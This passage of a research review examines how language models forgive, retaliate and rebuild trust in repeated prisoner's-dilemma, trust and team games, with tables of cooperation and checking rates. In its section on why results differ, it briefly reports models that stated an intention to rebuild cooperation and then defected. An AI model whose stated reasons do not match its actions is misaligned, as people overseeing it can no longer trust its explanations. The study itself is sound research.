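| **GPT-4o** | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | GRIM |
| **GPT-5** | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | between WSLS and Forgiver |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) |

Only Llama ever cooperated straight after a partner's defection. Its generosity of 26% is below the limit of one third for these payoffs. Unlike generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), it was more willing to cooperate after mutual defection than after the partner alone defected. Among the other four models, Claude went back to cooperating after retaliating, while GPT-4o never did.

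Pal and colleagues chose settings that make a model give nearly the same answer each time, so 50 trials with identical answers to one prompt are closer to a single observation than to 50 independent ones.

In an endless game, all five rules are Nash equilibria, meaning that no partner can earn more against them than they earn against copies of themselves. If the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's rules still qualify. Claude's rule narrowly fails. A partner that always defects against it alternates between 5 points and 1 point. Because the 5 comes first, the partner averages about 3.01 points a round, compared with the 3 that Claude's rule earns against a copy of itself.

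### What a second round of history changes

Pal and colleagues repeated the questions with the last two rounds in the prompt. Five of the sixteen possible histories are directly relevant to forgiveness and contrition. The numbers again show how often each model cooperated in 50 trials.

| Last two rounds | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated, then only the partner defected** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
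| **Only the partner defected, twice in a row** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Only the partner defected, then only the model did** | 50 | 3 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| **Both cooperated, then only the model defected** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 50 |
| **Only the model defected, then only the partner did** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 46 | 50 |

The third row repeats the situation GPT-4 faced in round 3 of the earlier experiment, where its partner had defected once, been retaliated against once and cooperated. GPT-4o did the same as GPT-4. Claude and Llama always resumed cooperation, and GPT-5 did so half the time.

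In the last row, the model was at fault and its partner has just retaliated. A contrite agent would accept this and cooperate, as Llama always did and GPT-5 nearly always did. Claude retaliated every time. When the prompt showed only one round, Claude always went back to cooperating after defecting against a cooperator. With two rounds in the prompt, it did this only if the partner had defected first, and kept defecting if its own defection was unprovoked.

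Llama forgave 38 of 50 first defections that came after a single cooperative round, but only 3 of 50 that came in the opening round. This fits the earlier argument that an early defection is harder to excuse. Llama never forgave two defections in a row, so it played much like tit-for-two-tats (TF2T), and a partner could exploit it in the same way by defecting every second round. At these rates, that partner would average about 3.7 points a round and Llama about 1.7.

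The counts also make it possible to calculate how two copies of a model would recover from a mistake. Suppose both have been cooperating, one defects by accident and no more accidents happen. Treating each count as a probability gives these average recovery times:

| Model | One round in the prompt | Two rounds in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | never | never |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 9.5 rounds | never |
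| **GPT-4o** | never | never |
| **GPT-5** | 3.2 rounds | 5.7 rounds |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 3.9 rounds | 1.2 rounds |

Two Claude agents fail to recover because Forgiver reliably corrects mistakes only when agents take turns. With one round in the prompt, the two agents would average 2.5 points a round, but with two rounds they would fall into a cycle that includes mutual defection and average 1.75.

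### Game length, payoffs and one added sentence

A sensible agent should forgive less as the chance of the game ending rises. Pal and colleagues added a sentence to the earlier one-round prompt giving that chance as 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%. Claude kept playing Forgiver at all four values. At 50%, the game lasts two rounds on average, and a partner that always defected against Claude could expect 7.3 points instead of the 6 it would get by cooperating.

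GPT-5 adapted more sensibly. After defecting against a cooperator, it returned to cooperation in 43 of 50 trials when the stated chance of the game ending was 1%, but in only 9 when it was 50%. Gemini opened with cooperation less often as the chance of ending rose. Llama switched from a version of generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger as soon as the prompt mentioned an ending probability, even 1%, and didn't change further at higher probabilities. When the prompt gave an ending probability, none of the five models ever cooperated immediately after a partner's defection. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models' cooperation also hardly responded to the chance of continuing.

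In games played move by move, all the models cooperated in every round when the prompt described a game of at least ten rounds. When it specified exactly ten, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round, so no model had a chance to forgive a defection in a later round.

To vary the payoffs, the researchers used a donation game in which cooperating gave the partner 10 points at a cost of between 0 and 10. Claude played Forgiver at every cost below 10. GPT-5 became less likely to resume cooperation as the cost rose. Llama's forgiveness varied erratically. It cooperated after a partner's defection in 43 trials at a cost of 1, 5 trials at a cost of 5, and 22 trials at a cost of 8. At a cost of 8, GTFT can safely forgive at most 20% of defections, and Llama forgave more than twice that share.

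Adding one sentence of instruction had larger effects. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated after its partner alone had defected.

| Model | No added sentence | Maximize own points | Score well without exploiting | Consider fairness | Act like a saint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude** | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| **Gemini** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 48 | 50 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0 | 0 | 50 | 3 | 50 |
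| **GPT-5** | 0 | 0 | 30 | 1 | 50 |
| **Llama** | 13 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Adding an instruction to maximize points made Claude always defect and Gemini and GPT-4o almost always defect, even though the original prompt already defined the reward as total points. An instruction not to exploit made Claude and GPT-4o cooperate after every outcome, so a partner could have taken 5 points from them in every round. An appeal to fairness made Gemini forgive almost every defection but didn't change Claude's response, so wording that makes one model more forgiving may not affect another.

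Pal and colleagues also calculated how the five inferred rules would score against each other in 15 versions of the game without strongly competitive or cooperative instructions. Claude's rule won 12 of the 15 tournaments. These tournaments tested forgiveness only mildly, because there were no errors and nearly all the rules opened with cooperation. With the original prompt, only Gemini sometimes defected in the first round, so the ranking depended entirely on how the rules dealt with those defections.

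### Tournaments with longer histories

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) showed models up to 20 past moves and asked them to explain each decision. The models played against ten classic programs, including TFT and GRIM. After each of five phases, the more successful players gained copies and the less successful lost them. In a final tournament, three language models played against a random player and a program that infers its partner's strategy. Each round of the games in the table had a 10% chance of being the last. The percentages show how often a model cooperated right after its partner defected.

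| Model | Mostly classic programs | Same, with a random player always present | Mostly language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 3% | 11% | 9% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 16% | 23% | 47% |
| **Claude 3 Haiku** | not tested | not tested | 63% |

Claude 3 Haiku also returned to cooperation most often after exploiting a partner, in 65% of cases, compared with 32% for GPT-4o mini and 16% for Gemini. Despite being forgiving, it grew from four copies to five, while Gemini grew from four to six and GPT-4o mini fell to three. Each tournament ran only once, so these small changes could easily be due to chance.

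Payne and Alloui-Cros treat the forgiveness rates as strategic fingerprints, or characteristic styles of play. But GPT-4o mini forgave three times as often in the last column as in the first, with the same prompt and the same chance of the game ending. The rates combine responses to first and later defections, by both reliable and unreliable partners, so a model may look more forgiving only because its partners gave it better reasons to forgive. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that the models recognized partners capable of reciprocity, which would also explain the change.

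When the chance of the game ending rose to 75%, Gemini cooperated in only 2% of its moves and grew to make up most of the population, while GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% of its moves and died out. The researchers analyzed ten of GPT-4o mini's explanations and found that it considered how soon the game might end in only three, and cooperated in all ten cases.

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, measured how fast players adjusted when a partner changed strategy partway through a game. Their results table gives 3.7 rounds for a language model and 5.4 for ten human participants, but some passages in the text describe the model as slower than people and others as faster. According to the text, people also cooperated more than the model after the change, while the table gives 62% for people and 67% for the model. The study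 doesn't name the models it tested, and its table of forgiveness rates lists only classic strategies.

When a partner switches from cooperation to constant defection, a player that adjusts quickly stops forgiving quickly, so fast adjustment isn't the same as forgiveness. A better test would have the partner return to cooperation, as in a demonstration in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026). In it, two firms chose how much to produce, and their joint profit was highest when each produced 3.75 units. When the experimenters raised one firm's output to 5.625, the agent running the other firm retaliated by producing 5. In the next round, the experimenters cut the first firm's output to 2.5, and the agent returned to 3.75.

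Smaller models show two opposite failures. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters in 30-round games. Each model played with programs that either took an unfair share of the gains from cooperation or were generous to the other player. The study measured how much lower a model's cooperation rate was after a partner's defection than after mutual cooperation.

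Three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, were on average 49 percentage points less likely to cooperate after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. Two models without this step hardly changed their behavior on average, but one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, was 28 points more likely to cooperate after a betrayal, which invites exploitation.

The reasoning models often defected because they calculated the payoff for only one round and left out how the partner would respond. Qwen3-8B, for example, would assume that its partner cooperates with some probability p, so that cooperating earns 3p points and defecting earns 4p + 1, which is always more. When Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best move for one round may not give the highest total, Qwen cooperated much more steadily with generous partners. The gap between its cooperation rates with generous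 and exploitative partners rose from 53 to 80 percentage points.

The reminder didn't make Qwen more forgiving of individual defections, though. Its cooperation rate still dropped about 90 points after a betrayal. TFT, GRIM and WSLS would show a drop of 100 points, and GTFT with a generosity of one third would show 67. A large drop therefore shows that a model retaliates, but not whether it later cooperates again.

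### Why the results differ

In the main experiments where models were unforgiving, the models were never told that a player could make a move by mistake. If a game has no errors, every defection is deliberate, and there is less reason to excuse one. People were also less lenient without errors in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues. GPT-4 played differently after reading one sentence about mistakes, which suggests that some of its apparent harshness came from the description of the game.

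Noise can also make a model's strategies perform worse. Pal and colleagues describe a study by Willis and colleagues in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote strategies for the game. Noise exposed weaknesses in Claude's strategies, leading to more mutual defection and lower payoffs.

The amount of history in the prompt also matters. A model shown only one round can't tell a partner's first defection from its tenth, whereas the players in the tournaments could judge a defection against a record. However, *The Memory Curse* links longer records to less cooperation. The experiments also differ in whether models explain their moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros required a written reason before each move, while Pal and colleagues asked for a single letter. A written reason may not match the move that follows. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), models often said they intended to rebuild cooperation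 and then defected.

A model that recognizes the prisoner's dilemma may repeat advice from its training data about how to play it. Singh and colleagues named the game in their prompt, and in some of the explanations that Payne and Alloui-Cros collected, models named the game or identified a partner's strategy as tit for tat. Pal and colleagues didn't name the game, but their main experiment used the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which a model could recognize. Claude kept the same rule when they changed the payoffs, which makes recognition less likely.

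The stated goal can also affect whether a model forgives, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other factors. Payne and Alloui-Cros told their models to maximize their total score, and Claude 3 Haiku still forgave most betrayals. Claude Sonnet 4 defected constantly under a similar instruction. But the two experiments also differed in the generation of Claude, the amount of history and the partners, any of which could explain the contrast.

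There is clearer evidence of a change between generations of GPT-4. Pal and colleagues report that GPT-4 defected in every round when Akata and colleagues' prompt mentioned even a tiny chance that the game would end, whereas GPT-4o, given a prompt with a similar sentence, cooperated on its first move and after mutual cooperation. But newer models aren't consistently more forgiving. GPT-3.5 was more forgiving than GPT-4, and Llama 3 was much harsher than Llama 2 or Llama 3.3, though different researchers tested these models in different games.

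Developers have since released successors to GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.3, but the early results still influence how researchers describe current systems. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), for example, cites the experiments with GPT-4 and the early Llama models as evidence that language models rarely restore trust after a betrayal.

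*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeated an earlier study with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini, and found a bias toward cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models in 38 games. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 71.5% of its moves, and in one example it cooperated right after a defection to rebuild trust. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 56.8% of its moves and GPT-5 Nano in 1.5%.

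## How trust recovers over a longer record

The experiments with language models described so far mostly covered the next few moves after a defection. An agent that deals with one partner for weeks has a longer record, in which the defection may be one bad entry among dozens of good ones. Two 2026 studies seem to conflict on how models use such a record. Chen found that the more capable models check a teammate less as its good record grows, in most cases even after a failure. In *The Memory Curse*, many models cooperated less when they could see more of the past.

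### Trust as reduced checking

Cooperation is an imperfect measure of trust, because an agent may cooperate with a partner while watching it closely. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead defines trust as reduced monitoring. In its model, checking whether a partner cooperated lowers an agent's payoff, much as testing a data file for errors takes up a client's time. A tit-for-tat (TFT) agent checks every round. A trusting agent starts the same way, but once it has seen enough cooperation, it cooperates without checking in most rounds and checks at random in, for example, one round in four. If it finds a defection, it returns to TFT for the rest of the game.

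A trusting agent of this kind overlooks three quarters of a trusted partner's mistakes because it never sees them. Perret and colleagues simulated populations whose members played the prisoner's dilemma and copied successful strategies. Adding the trusting strategy increased cooperation, even though they also added one that builds up trust and then always defects. The increase was largest when 2% to 3% of moves were errors.

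Failing to check for a defection has the same effect on a partner's incentives as forgiving it. With the standard payoffs, generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) can leave at most a third of defections unpunished, so an agent that retaliates once for each defection it finds must check at least two thirds of the time. Each defection gains the partner 2 points, so an agent that checks one round in four must deduct at least 8 points for each defection it catches, for example by retaliating for three rounds.

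The simulations left out a partner that defects now and then until the agent catches it, then accepts one retaliation and cooperates afterwards. Against an agent that checks one round in four, this partner would defect four times on average and end up 5 points ahead.

### Six models and an unreliable teammate

Chen measured trust in language models by the same principle. In her survival game, four agents need a four-part password to escape, and each has the answer to only one part. Three are copies of the model she is testing, and the fourth follows a script. In each round, an agent can pass, spend one of its four coins to check another agent's part, or volunteer a full password. A correct password lets all the survivors escape with their remaining coins, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random.

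The agents carried a running summary from one game to the next. In the runs with failures, they played eleven games, and the scripted teammate gave wrong answers on a fixed schedule. For comparison, Chen ran each model without memory of earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game, and the share of checks aimed at the scripted teammate, in games where that teammate's answer was right.

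| Model | Checks, no memory | Checks, reliable teammate | Checks, one failure in game 1 | Share aimed at teammate, no memory | Share aimed at teammate, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| **GPT-5.1** | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
| **GPT-5.4 mini** | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
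| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

The first four models checked a reliable teammate roughly 60% to 85% less than they did without any history. When the teammate had failed once early on, Opus and GPT-5.1 made only part of this reduction, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made none. Chen describes both Claude models as responding to a failure by checking the whole team again. The figures support this for Opus, but Sonnet checked a teammate with one early failure no more than one that never failed.

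Chen contrasts this broad suspicion with the behavior of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which aimed a much larger share of their checks at the culprit. But Gemini also checked everyone else more than it did in runs with a reliable teammate. Multiplying the averages suggests that about two thirds of Gemini's extra checks went to agents that had never failed, while about two thirds of GPT-5.1's went to the culprit. In a larger system, broad suspicion would mean that one unreliable agent leads to more checks on all the others.

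Suspicion lowered Gemini's score considerably. With a reliable teammate, it finished with 3.79 coins per agent per game, almost the best score, but when the teammate failed once, in the first game, it averaged 2.53. Even losing every coin in that first game would only have lowered the average over eleven games to about 3.45, so most of the loss came in later games, when the teammate was right.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hardly ever stopped checking, had the lowest score on every schedule. In the runs with failures, 99% of its deaths happened because nobody volunteered. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible is not a safety policy. But this depends on the game, in which agents die for waiting. Flash's caution might be sensible where delay does little harm and a wrong answer does a lot.

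### Early, late and repeated failures

Two failures can come together or apart, and early or late. Chen gives full results for the two Claude models.

| Games in which the teammate failed | Opus, checks per game | Opus, share aimed at teammate | Sonnet, checks per game | Sonnet, share aimed at teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1.3 | 12% | 2.2 | 24% |
| **1** | 2.1 | 25% | 2.2 | 25% |
| **1 and 2** | 2.2 | 53% | 2.1 | 57% |
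| **1, 2 and 3** | 2.6 | 59% | 2.2 | 45% |
| **4 and 5** | 2.5 | 27% | 2.9 | 39% |
| **1 and 5** | 2.3 | 37% | 2.1 | 24% |

Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at a teammate that had failed in the first two games, but 24% at one that had failed in games 1 and 5. It made about the same number of checks in both cases, so the timing of the failures changed which teammates it checked. Opus showed a smaller difference. Part of that difference comes from the averaging, because when the failures were in games 1 and 5, three of the nine games in the average came before the second failure. If Opus aimed a quarter of its checks at the teammate in those three games, as it did after a single failure, the share in the other six was about 43%.

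Chen suggests that models store the past as a short story, in which two failures in a row become "this teammate is unreliable" and two scattered failures do not. Or a second failure may make the culprit easier to identify, since the agents never see a wrong answer directly and have to infer it from conflicting answers or from the death of a volunteer. Whatever the explanation, an agent that allows for temporary outages should lose more trust after two scattered failures than after two in a row, because two failures in a row may have one cause and two failures months apart probably don't.

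In the last three games, Opus aimed 55% of its checks at a teammate that had failed in games 1 and 2, and 39% at one that had failed in games 4 and 5, after a good record. The other models aimed a larger share at the teammate that had failed later: 92% compared with 82% for GPT-5.1, and 43% compared with 21% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Opus may not have been more forgiving of late failures. Both Claude models made more checks over the whole run when the failures came in games 4 and 5, so a late failure may have made them warier of the team in general.

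People can also resume cooperation without fully regaining trust. In the first experiment by Lount and colleagues, participants whose partner had defected after ten good rounds later cooperated as often as those whose partner had never defected. Yet they rated their partner's trustworthiness at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for a partner that had never defected and 4.6 for one that had defected in the opening rounds. Their moves alone would not have revealed the distrust that remained after the late defection.

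### Wrong answers and selfish choices

The failures in Chen's game came from a lack of competence, not defection, so her results show how models come to rely again on a source that has been wrong, but not whether the same models would cooperate again with a partner that had taken advantage of them. *Promises and Lies* also separates the harm done by an untrustworthy act from the effect of deception, and Chen's teammate had made no promise it could break.

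The injured agent also faces a different choice. In Chen's game, it can pay one coin to protect itself from a teammate it doubts and still work with that teammate, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it can find out whether its partner has changed only by cooperating and risking another loss. The scripted teammate also didn't react when others checked it, so suspicion couldn't start the kind of cycle of retaliation that two tit-for-tat agents fall into.

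### When models see more of the past

The experiments in *The Memory Curse* did allow for feuds. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds. The researchers varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80. They tested seven open models in four games, with three runs of each combination.

The games included the prisoner's dilemma and what the study calls a trust game, which is similar but has different payoffs for the two players. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a pool that grows by half and is then shared equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a sum from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower sum, but whoever named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less.

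In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, the researchers classified cooperation as declining when the models could see a longer history. In the other ten, it stayed at 90% or higher once the models could see at least two rounds. The table shows cooperation rates for some of the models.

| Game and model | 1 round visible | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 20 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
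| **Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B** | 99% | 92% | 36% | 17% | 21% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, Mistral 7B** | 100% | 97% | 94% | 94% | 85% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, each of the other five** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Trust game, GPT-OSS-120B** | 83% | 93% | 99% | 15% | 7% |
| **Trust game, Llama 3.3 70B** | 100% | 51% | 47% | 46% | 7% |
| **Trust game, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B** | 100% | 98% | 92% | 99% | 98% |

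The effect was large for some models but not general. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated almost perfectly however much they could see, so they had almost no defections to forgive. GPT-OSS-120B also cooperated almost perfectly there, but its cooperation collapsed in the trust game. The count of 18 includes some small declines, such as Mistral's drop from 38% to 35% in the trust game.

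The researchers also paired two copies of the same model, one that saw two past rounds and one that saw 80. In the trust game, the short-memory copy of Llama 4 Scout cooperated in 32% of rounds and the long-memory copy in 4%. Both had played the same games, which suggests that the longer record itself made the second copy less cooperative. But the short-memory copy was always the first player, and payoffs in this game depend on the role, so the role may explain part of the gap. In the public goods game, adding one long-memory agent to a group cut cooperation among copies of GPT-OSS-20B from 47% to 28%, but slightly raised it among copies of Llama 4 Scout.

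### Three tests of the cause

A long prompt might simply confuse a model. To test this, the researchers kept the trust game prompt at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. The next table compares the results with those for real records of 80 rounds and two rounds.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds | 78 invented good rounds and 2 real ones |
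|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 12B** | 10% | 51% | 84% |
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | 3% | 29% | 36% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 7% | 51% | 97% |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | 2% | 45% | 88% |
| **Mistral 7B** | 35% | 38% | 45% |

The first and last columns use prompts of the same length, so length alone can't explain the collapse, and the models responded to the contents of the record. All five also cooperated more with a long, good record than with a short one, so the test doesn't support the idea that short memory is best in itself. However, the good record was false, and a model that cooperates because of 78 rounds that never happened would be easy to exploit if a partner could tamper with its memory.

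A second test removed the written reasoning that models produced before each move. With 80 rounds visible in the trust game, Llama 3.3 cooperated in 7% of its moves when it reasoned in writing and in all of them when it didn't. The researchers conclude that reasoning worsens the problem because it lets a model list past defections and justify retaliation. But they illustrate this with the game in which reasoning did the most harm to each model. In the trust game, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 91% to 2% without written reasoning, and Gemma cooperated in almost none of its moves, compared with 10% when it reasoned. Written reasoning therefore worsens the decline in some cases but isn't necessary for it.

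The third test tried to change how a model reasons. The researchers collected explanations that models had written in the public goods game and selected those with forward-looking reasoning, for example about the long-term benefits of cooperation. They then fine-tuned Mistral 7B (trained it further) on 1,751 of these. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game. It also rose in games outside the training data, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma. Its scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and coding hardly changed.

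The researchers take this as evidence that a lack of forward-looking reasoning helps cause the decline. They chose the explanations for their style, not for the move that followed, but 98% ended in cooperation. Mistral may therefore have learned to cooperate whatever its partner does, which would produce the same near-perfect scores against its own copies. Training it on equally cooperative explanations that don't look ahead would help to distinguish this from an effect of forward-looking reasoning, as would a game against a partner that always defects, which the study didn't include. It is also hard to tell forgiveness from unconditional cooperation with other training methods.

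An analysis of 378,000 explanations has a similar problem. As the visible record grew from two rounds to 80, GPT-OSS-20B used 57% fewer cooperative words, such as "trust" and "mutual", while defensive words, such as "risk" and "betray", became slightly less common. The researchers infer that models lose their intention to cooperate rather than becoming more suspicious. But models also have less cooperation to describe once their games have settled into mutual defection, which could explain the drop in cooperative words.

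### How a record can support trust or prolong a feud

An experiment with people helps to reconcile the two studies. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had 368 students play 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight. The computer matched players anonymously each round and showed them what had happened in up to four of their most recent meetings with that partner, with the number varying by group. Cooperation in the second half of the game was highest, at about 60%, when people saw two past meetings. It was significantly lower when they saw four, and only about 10% when they saw none.

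A longer record made both cooperation and conflict more stable. After unbroken cooperation, people who saw more past meetings were less likely to defect. In the model that Ma and colleagues fitted to the results, the chance of breaking off cooperation fell from 30% with one visible meeting to less than 1% with four. But after unbroken defection, people who saw only one past meeting were more likely to try cooperating again than those who saw more.

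The same pattern would explain much of the difference between Chen's results and those of *The Memory Curse*. Chen's teammate kept giving correct answers whatever the models did, so the record steadily improved after a failure. When two copies of a model play each other, one defection can provoke another, and both defections enter the record that each model reads before its next move. The outcome depends on how the early rounds go. With 80 rounds visible, Llama 4 Scout averaged 46% cooperation in the public goods game, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points between runs.

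The two studies also can't be compared directly. Chen's models shared a goal and read a summary of at most ten earlier games, while the other study's models had partly conflicting interests and read every visible round in full. No model appears in both studies, so the type of record or the choice of models could explain some of the contrast.

A good record can also earn trust when interests conflict. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had language-model agents play repeated games of Avalon, in which some players secretly work against the rest. When agents remembered earlier games, they included players with good reputations in teams 46% more often. But the game assigned roles at random each time, so a player's past loyalty was weak evidence of its next role.

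### How long a defection should stay visible

If old defections can keep a feud going, an agent could delete them after a while. *The Memory Curse* suggests further research on selective forgetting and on summaries of the past. Developers already build memory systems that forget, though for other reasons. The system in *Selective Forgetting* (2026) removes obsolete and little-used memories to keep an agent's store manageable. It might delete the record of an old defection, but it could just as easily delete the record of good conduct that would have led the agent to excuse a new one.

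One objection to forgetting is that it helps repeat offenders. Suppose an agent excuses one defection among the rounds it can see but retaliates if it sees two. A partner that knows this can defect once, wait until the defection disappears from view and defect again. The first two columns of figures below show what each side earns with the standard payoffs and no accidental defections. The last two show how often an honest partner would have at least two accidental defections in view.

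| Rounds visible | Repeat offender's points per round | Forgiving agent's points per round | Honest partner looks guilty, 1% errors | Honest partner looks guilty, 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 4.00 | 1.50 | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| **10** | 3.20 | 2.70 | 0.4% | 9% |
| **20** | 3.10 | 2.85 | 2% | 26% |
| **80** | 3.03 | 2.96 | 19% | 91% |

An agent that remembers only two rounds is easy to exploit. If it remembers 80 rounds, a partner gains little by exploiting it, but with a fixed limit of one defection and a 5% error rate, it would retaliate against an honest partner most of the time. An agent with a long memory should therefore compare the number of defections with the number it would expect from errors, which in this example is four.

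However long the memory is, this repeat offender still earns slightly more than an honest partner's 3 points a round. Perret and colleagues suggest that exploiting rebuilt trust might not succeed, because the exploiter must first cooperate for a long time. But if the other agent cooperates during that time, the exploiter earns 3 points a round while it waits, just as an honest partner would. With a longer wait, it defects less often, but each defection is still profitable. Defections stop being profitable only if each one carries an expected penalty of at least 2 points, as under GTFT, or if the exploiter has to cooperate through some rounds of retaliation before the agent trusts it again.

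An agent can also use different parts of its record for different decisions. It could base its next move on the last few rounds, so that an old defection doesn't provoke retaliation. It could also count defections and total rounds over the whole record to detect a partner that defects more often than errors would explain. At a 5% error rate, as calculated earlier, an agent using this count needs about 130 rounds on average to become seriously suspicious of a partner that deliberately defects in one round in twenty. An agent that deletes everything older than 20 rounds would rarely gather enough evidence. Designers of shared reputation scores face a similar choice when they decide how quickly to reduce the weight of an old offense.

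## Apologies and compensation

Besides behaving well afterwards, an agent that has defected can apologize if the two sides can exchange messages, or compensate the injured agent if they can transfer points. An apology helps the injured agent decide what to do only if a partner that intends to defect again is less likely to apologize than one that intends to cooperate.

### When an apology carries information

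In an earlier example, one defection lowered an agent's belief that its partner was cooperative to 32%. If the partner then apologizes, and hostile partners are as likely to apologize as cooperative ones, the belief stays at 32%. If hostile partners apologize half as often, it rises to 48%, and it reaches 100% only if they never apologize. An apology that commits the sender to nothing is easy to copy, and a partner that hopes to exploit the agent again has good reason to send one. The lack of an apology can be stronger evidence, because if cooperative partners always apologize for mistakes, one that doesn't is probably not cooperative.

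A cost can separate the two kinds of partner if only one of them is willing to pay it. Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, give the condition as

b_e < a < b_c × w/(1 − w),

where a is the cost of the apology, b_e is the gain from exploiting the partner once, b_c is the gain from one round of cooperation, and w/(1 − w) is the expected number of further rounds. The exploiter won't pay more than it can gain from one more defection, while the cooperative partner will pay anything up to the value of the whole future relationship.

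The same reasoning works with the standard payoffs. Suppose the injured agent will defect for good unless it receives an apology that requires the sender to give up points. A cooperative partner that is forgiven earns 3 points instead of 1 in every further round, an expected gain of 2w/(1 − w), where w is the chance of another round. An exploiter earns 5 instead of 1 in the next round, if there is one, and then loses the agent's trust, so its expected gain is 4w. When w is 99%, an apology that takes between about 4 and 198 points is worthwhile for the cooperative partner but not for the exploiter. The range is 3.5 to 14 points when w is 7/8, and it disappears when w is 1/2. Ho (2012), in *Apologies as Signals*, likewise predicts that apologies are more frequent in long relationships.

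Signals that take no effort or resources to send can still be honest if lying has consequences later. Ohtsubo and Watanabe discuss a model of female monkeys that grunt to show they are in a peaceful mood. If a monkey grunts and then attacks, that partner never believes it again, so grunting honestly is the better strategy as long as future peaceful contact is worth more than one successful attack. This doesn't keep a sender honest if it places little value on the relationship, which is the kind of sender an injured agent worries about.

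An agent can also forgive without believing the apology. As calculated earlier, if another round is 99% likely, trying cooperation once more is worthwhile even when there is only about a 0.5% chance that the partner is cooperative. In that case the agent should try again whether or not its partner has apologized.

It also matters who, if anyone, receives what the defector gives up. The table compares ways of making amends for one accidental defection, assuming cooperation resumes as soon as the amends are complete. The figures are points gained or lost compared with steady cooperation.

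| Amends | Agent at fault | Injured agent | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Free apology** | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| **Accepting one retaliation, as in contrite tit-for-tat** | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| **Giving up 4 points that nobody receives** | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| **Paying the injured agent 3 points** | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Paying the injured agent 4 points** | −2 | +1 | −1 |

If the agent at fault transfers 3 points to the injured agent, it ends up no worse off than after one retaliation, and the injured agent is fully compensated. The pair also keeps the point that retaliation would destroy, because the transfer only moves points between them.

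### Agreements that put a price on defection

An agent that has just taken 5 points may prefer to keep them. In *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?*, Han, Pereira and colleagues tested whether a prior agreement would make such agents compensate their partners. In their 2013 simulation, cooperating costs an agent 1 point and gives its partner 2, games last ten rounds on average, and 5% of moves are errors. An agent called COMA offers its partner a long-term agreement to cooperate, which costs 1 point to set up. Under the agreement, an agent that defects against a cooperator must pay its partner 2 points. If it refuses, it owes a penalty of 2.5 points and the relationship ends.

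The population consisted of COMA, unconditional cooperators and three kinds of defector. Some refused the agreement, some accepted it but never paid, and some defected and paid every time. COMA made up the population 75% of the time. When Han and colleagues removed the agreement and its penalty, agents that apologized and paid made up the population only 23% of the time. Agents that accepted payments but never made them did best, at 48%. Agents that paid voluntarily could compete with them only when the benefit of cooperation was more than six times its cost, and under those conditions simpler rules such as tit-for-tat (TFT) can sustain cooperation anyway.

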